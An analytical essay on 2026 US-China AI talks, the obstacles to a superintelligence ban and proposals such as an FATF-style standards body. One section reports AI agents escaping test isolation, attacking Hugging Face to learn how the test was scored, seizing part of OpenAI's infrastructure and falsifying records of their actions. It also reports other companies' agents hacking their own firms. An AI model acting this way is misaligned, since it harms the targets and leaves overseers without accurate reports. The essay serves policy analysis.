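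When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, American officials were worried about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would write a protocol to keep models like Mythos away from "non-state actors" (reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Bessent*, 2026). The Cold War superpowers had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons for a similar reason. After the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

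Xi visited Washington in September. By then the Trump administration had begun calling all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the term covered ordinary chatbots as well as the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and said both countries had agreed to use the new term. Stan (2026) quotes this announcement in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

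The Chinese text differed slightly, calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and saying only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The differences are small, but governments that use different names for their subject will find it hard to write a legal definition of superintelligence.

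The two governments also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel would also work only if both sides answered when contacted. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

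On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

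### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general call from Xi to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

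Bessent's wording leaves much unclear. He said that people must be involved in "any" military decision, but also that AI must not act alone in "major" actions. The first rule would require an operator to approve every shot a drone fired, but the second might not. Even a strict rule might have little effect if an officer has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

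The understanding has not obviously slowed either country's military. In September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. The two presidents held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, which produced only a promise of more talks on nuclear risks.

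| When and where | What they agreed | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | People control any decision to use nuclear weapons | How anyone would check |
| May 2026, Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | What it could decide |
| September 2026, Washington | Regular exchanges and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, reported but unwritten | Which decisions, and how much involvement |
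| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Nearly everything |

None of these agreements limits what either country may develop, lets anyone inspect a data centre, or sets a penalty. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence would do all three.

### Why Washington refuses to slow down

American officials oppose a slowdown mainly because they think the United States is winning. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that America must stay ahead. In June Bessent had called the prospect of China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). He also thinks the American lead makes talks possible, and doubts that China would hold them if it were this far ahead. On that view, a slowdown would weaken the American position in the negotiations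 meant to arrange it.

Bessent also made a defensive argument, telling CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that American companies at the frontier provide the best protection. A country does need good AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. But his claim about where attacks come from is hard to reconcile with the best-known attack of 2026, which came from an American company's own agents.

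The Trump administration also objects to some AI rules on economic and sovereignty grounds. Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Mild guardrails that Trump negotiates directly with Xi are consistent with these positions, but a worldwide ban would be neither mild nor bilateral.

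Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives a less ideological explanation. Americans who want to change how companies develop or deploy today's AI can mostly do so through their own state and federal institutions, so they need little from other countries. This is convincing for ordinary regulation but fails for superintelligence, because an American law cannot stop a Chinese project.

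### Why Beijing has offered no limit either

Chinese leaders sound more favourable to controls. In the summer Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. But he has not publicly offered to stop Chinese companies from building any kind of AI, and his government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

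Beijing's stated complaint is that the terms are unequal. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, describes Xi's appearance at an AI conference in Shanghai in July as a sign that AI has become a pillar of China's foreign policy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, Global Times, 2026). Bessent would probably agree with Cui's description of the American position.

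A slowdown looks like a trap to China, because the United States would keep its lead in models and chips and would still be ahead if the pause collapsed. China could reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously chips, but Washington is moving the other way. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy, under licence, is the second-tier H200, and Trump has said he would prefer to sell only "older chips" or even none.

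### What pushed the other way in 2026

The strongest pressure for controls came from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. The testing organisation METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Trager (2026), in Foreign Affairs, adds that the agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and falsified records of their actions.

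Trager lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Tencent among the other companies that later found their agents had hacked the companies themselves, outside businesses or governments. Tencent's case matters most for diplomacy because it means Chinese officials can't dismiss the problem as American carelessness. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda.

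The companies also asked for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Neither company promised to stop building more powerful models. In November Alexandr Wang, who had helped write the paper that introduced MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

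Executives' calls for a slowdown or a treaty weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, that wealthy companies would lobby against any limit. They also make it politically easier for a president to act. This holds even if executives have selfish reasons for wanting their competitors to slow down, or call for a treaty knowing that they won't get one.

The American government has shown that it can restrict AI companies quickly. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and it reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that it lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Because the president can lift such restrictions as easily as he imposes them, Beijing would be foolish to rely on them.

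This pressure produced an incident channel and a promise of guardrails, which are sensible responses to an attack on a website. Neither president concluded from the incidents that stopping development was safer than patching the problem. Trump, who still calls the technology "almost completely good", drew roughly the opposite conclusion.

### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, takes the hardest line on talks, arguing that China would sign an agreement and cheat. The closest precedent gives this view some support. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline, much as Trump and Xi did for AI in 2026. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, though the decline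 had begun before the deal. By late 2018 American officials were publicly saying that China was violating the deal.

The 2015 deal had no inspectors, and each side could dispute who had carried out a given attack, so it is better evidence about unverified promises than about Chinese ones. Xi made his promise while Washington was preparing sanctions over hacking, which suggests that a penalty short of war can at least get Beijing to negotiate.

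China also has reasons to distrust the United States. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A Chinese negotiator could say that the Americans sign agreements and then leave them. An agreement is still possible, but both sides' complaints make an unverified promise nearly worthless for something as valuable as superintelligence.

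Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is probably the right design, but the 2026 agreements have neither. A brake is enforceable only if each side can see when the other should apply it and can respond if the other doesn't.

### Making AI safer without a bargain

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks from its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange some of what they learn. American researchers could share ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Chinese regulators could explain how they register and test models,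 which they have done for several years without greatly slowing their companies.

Some of this knowledge is risky to share, because a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build a model with that ability. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a method makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it.

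Each side would also learn from the talks how seriously the other takes the danger. Without that information, leaders assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win. An official who claims to be testing for a risk may be lying, but it is hard to fake knowledge through several hours of technical conversation. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action on it.

This approach could make a later ban easier or harder to sign. In the earlier example, a president puts the risk of extinction at 5% from an American superintelligence and 30% from a Chinese one, and so prefers a ban only if the chance of successful Chinese cheating is below one in six. If the talks convinced the president that the Chinese risk was really 10%, that threshold would rise to one in two. If research instead made only American systems safer, cutting their risk to 2% while the Chinese risk stayed at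 30%, the threshold would fall to one in 15. Sharing safety methods with a rival therefore helps supporters of a ban as well as Sheehan, who treats binding agreements as a bonus.

He insists that the dialogue should not let China trade safety measures for chips. He argues that a government that tests its models only as a concession will test them badly, and that Washington should walk away from talks on those terms. He is right about testing, which takes real effort, but a state can comply with a ban by not training a model, whatever its motives.

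### Shared danger, and whether there is a race

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful. He argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants to cause a catastrophe, and that this instinct for self-preservation may be enough to bring rivals together. He supports a global compact with common definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and plans for a joint response. His examples of cooperation in bad times include the ozone treaty and a recent UN convention on cybercrime.

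The argument explains why Trump and Xi are talking. But a government can share a fear and still reject every remedy that would constrain it, and the United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in 2025. Greminger's compact would impose few enough obligations that both powers could accept it, but a state could therefore join it and keep working towards superintelligence.

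The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson make the more radical argument that Washington has misunderstood its own interests, because there is no AI race to win. If they are right, neither country has a reason to take risks to finish first. Recent events make their view somewhat plausible. American companies have led for years, but Chinese companies have kept matching them within months, partly by training on their models' outputs, and neither country has gained anything like permanent dominance.

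This argument could do more for a ban than another survey of experts, because it addresses the reason American officials give for racing. Its weak point is automated AI research, which could make a seven-month lead decisive. Someone who doubts that there is anything to win must also doubt that superintelligence would bring its owner lasting power. If they doubt this because an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too, the disagreement is again about the probability of catastrophe.

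### What other countries could do

Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, also sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development. He proposes an international body that would write AI safety standards and certify the countries that meet them, which he says governments could set up within months.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It checks whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fail on public grey and black lists. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because a mistake could bring billions in fines and cut off their access to dollars. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions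 have committed to its standards.

An AI version could require governments to make companies accept outside safety tests and to forbid models that pose severe biological risks. It could also let AI systems design their successors only under strict supervision, with people able to stop the process. Since laws are public, other countries could easily see whether a government had adopted the rules. Cloud companies and AI developers would supply information about what was happening in practice.

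Members could penalize badly regulated countries through trade, by refusing to buy their AI products or to supply them. Middle powers have unusual strength here. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Germany makes the optics for those machines, South Korea makes the memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, may be a natural ally, since he said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international rules.

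Refusing to buy from an AI company would affect it very differently from refusing to sell to it. Suppose an American AI company makes 40% of its profit in member countries, and following the safety standards would cost it 10% of its profit. It will follow them to keep those customers. Now suppose the rule forbids superintelligence, which the company expects to multiply its profits by ten. Even after losing 40% of its market, it would make six times as much as before, so it would rather build superintelligence. But without new chips, it might be unable to. Middle powers that wanted to stop superintelligence would therefore have to cut off supplies, which is far more hostile than refusing to buy.

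Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would find it hard to withhold chip technology from the United States. The first three rely on American military protection, and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain important American parts. These countries have restricted chip technology before, but against China and with Washington's encouragement. A joint threat against the United States would not be very believable unless they feared superintelligence more than losing American support.

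The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has a mixed record, and its penalties mostly work on countries that need the great powers' banks. It has put Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates on its grey list. A 2016 review found that American rules on disclosing who owns companies failed FATF standards, but the FATF never listed the United States. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted Russia by the end of 2025, despite Ukrainian requests.

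Trager's body could still be useful. It would spread better safety rules and give governments practice in agreeing on what is dangerous. After an accident, strengthening it would also be easier than creating a new body. The FATF, for example, adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the FATF began with American support, whereas Trager's body would have to start against the wishes of an American government that has asked the G20, the main forum of large economies, to leave AI alone.

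### What would have to change before a ban

Before Washington and Beijing could seriously negotiate a ban, several things would have to be different:

1. American leaders would have to stop believing that the first country to build the most powerful AI wins. They could come to think either that nobody can control such a system or that the prize is smaller than it looks.
2. Washington would have to accept some international limit on AI. A president who calls global rules "globalist" could still make a private deal with Xi, but could hardly lead a worldwide coalition to enforce it.
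3. China would need terms that didn't preserve its inferior position for good. That probably means chips, or shared control of some computing power. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out placing important ones in neutral countries as a guarantee.
4. The two governments would need a name and a definition for what they were banning. While SI means all AI, a ban on superintelligence sounds to an American official like a ban on chatbots.
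5. Both would have to put their promises in writing and let the other side check them. They have not yet done this even for human control of military decisions, which costs them much less.
6. Each would have to make its promise outlast a change of mind. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a deal without one depends on the next president. In China the difficulty is that no independent court or legislature could hold Xi to his word.

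Public opinion might help with the first two. Voters from both American parties opposed unlimited data-centre building in the November midterm elections, and outages had already led Trump to replace his cyber director. Opposing data centres is far from supporting a ban, but it gives politicians a reason to question whether faster AI development is always better.

Trump and Xi should have another chance to talk in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could realistically put the Shenzhen understanding in writing or agree on a definition of an AI incident.
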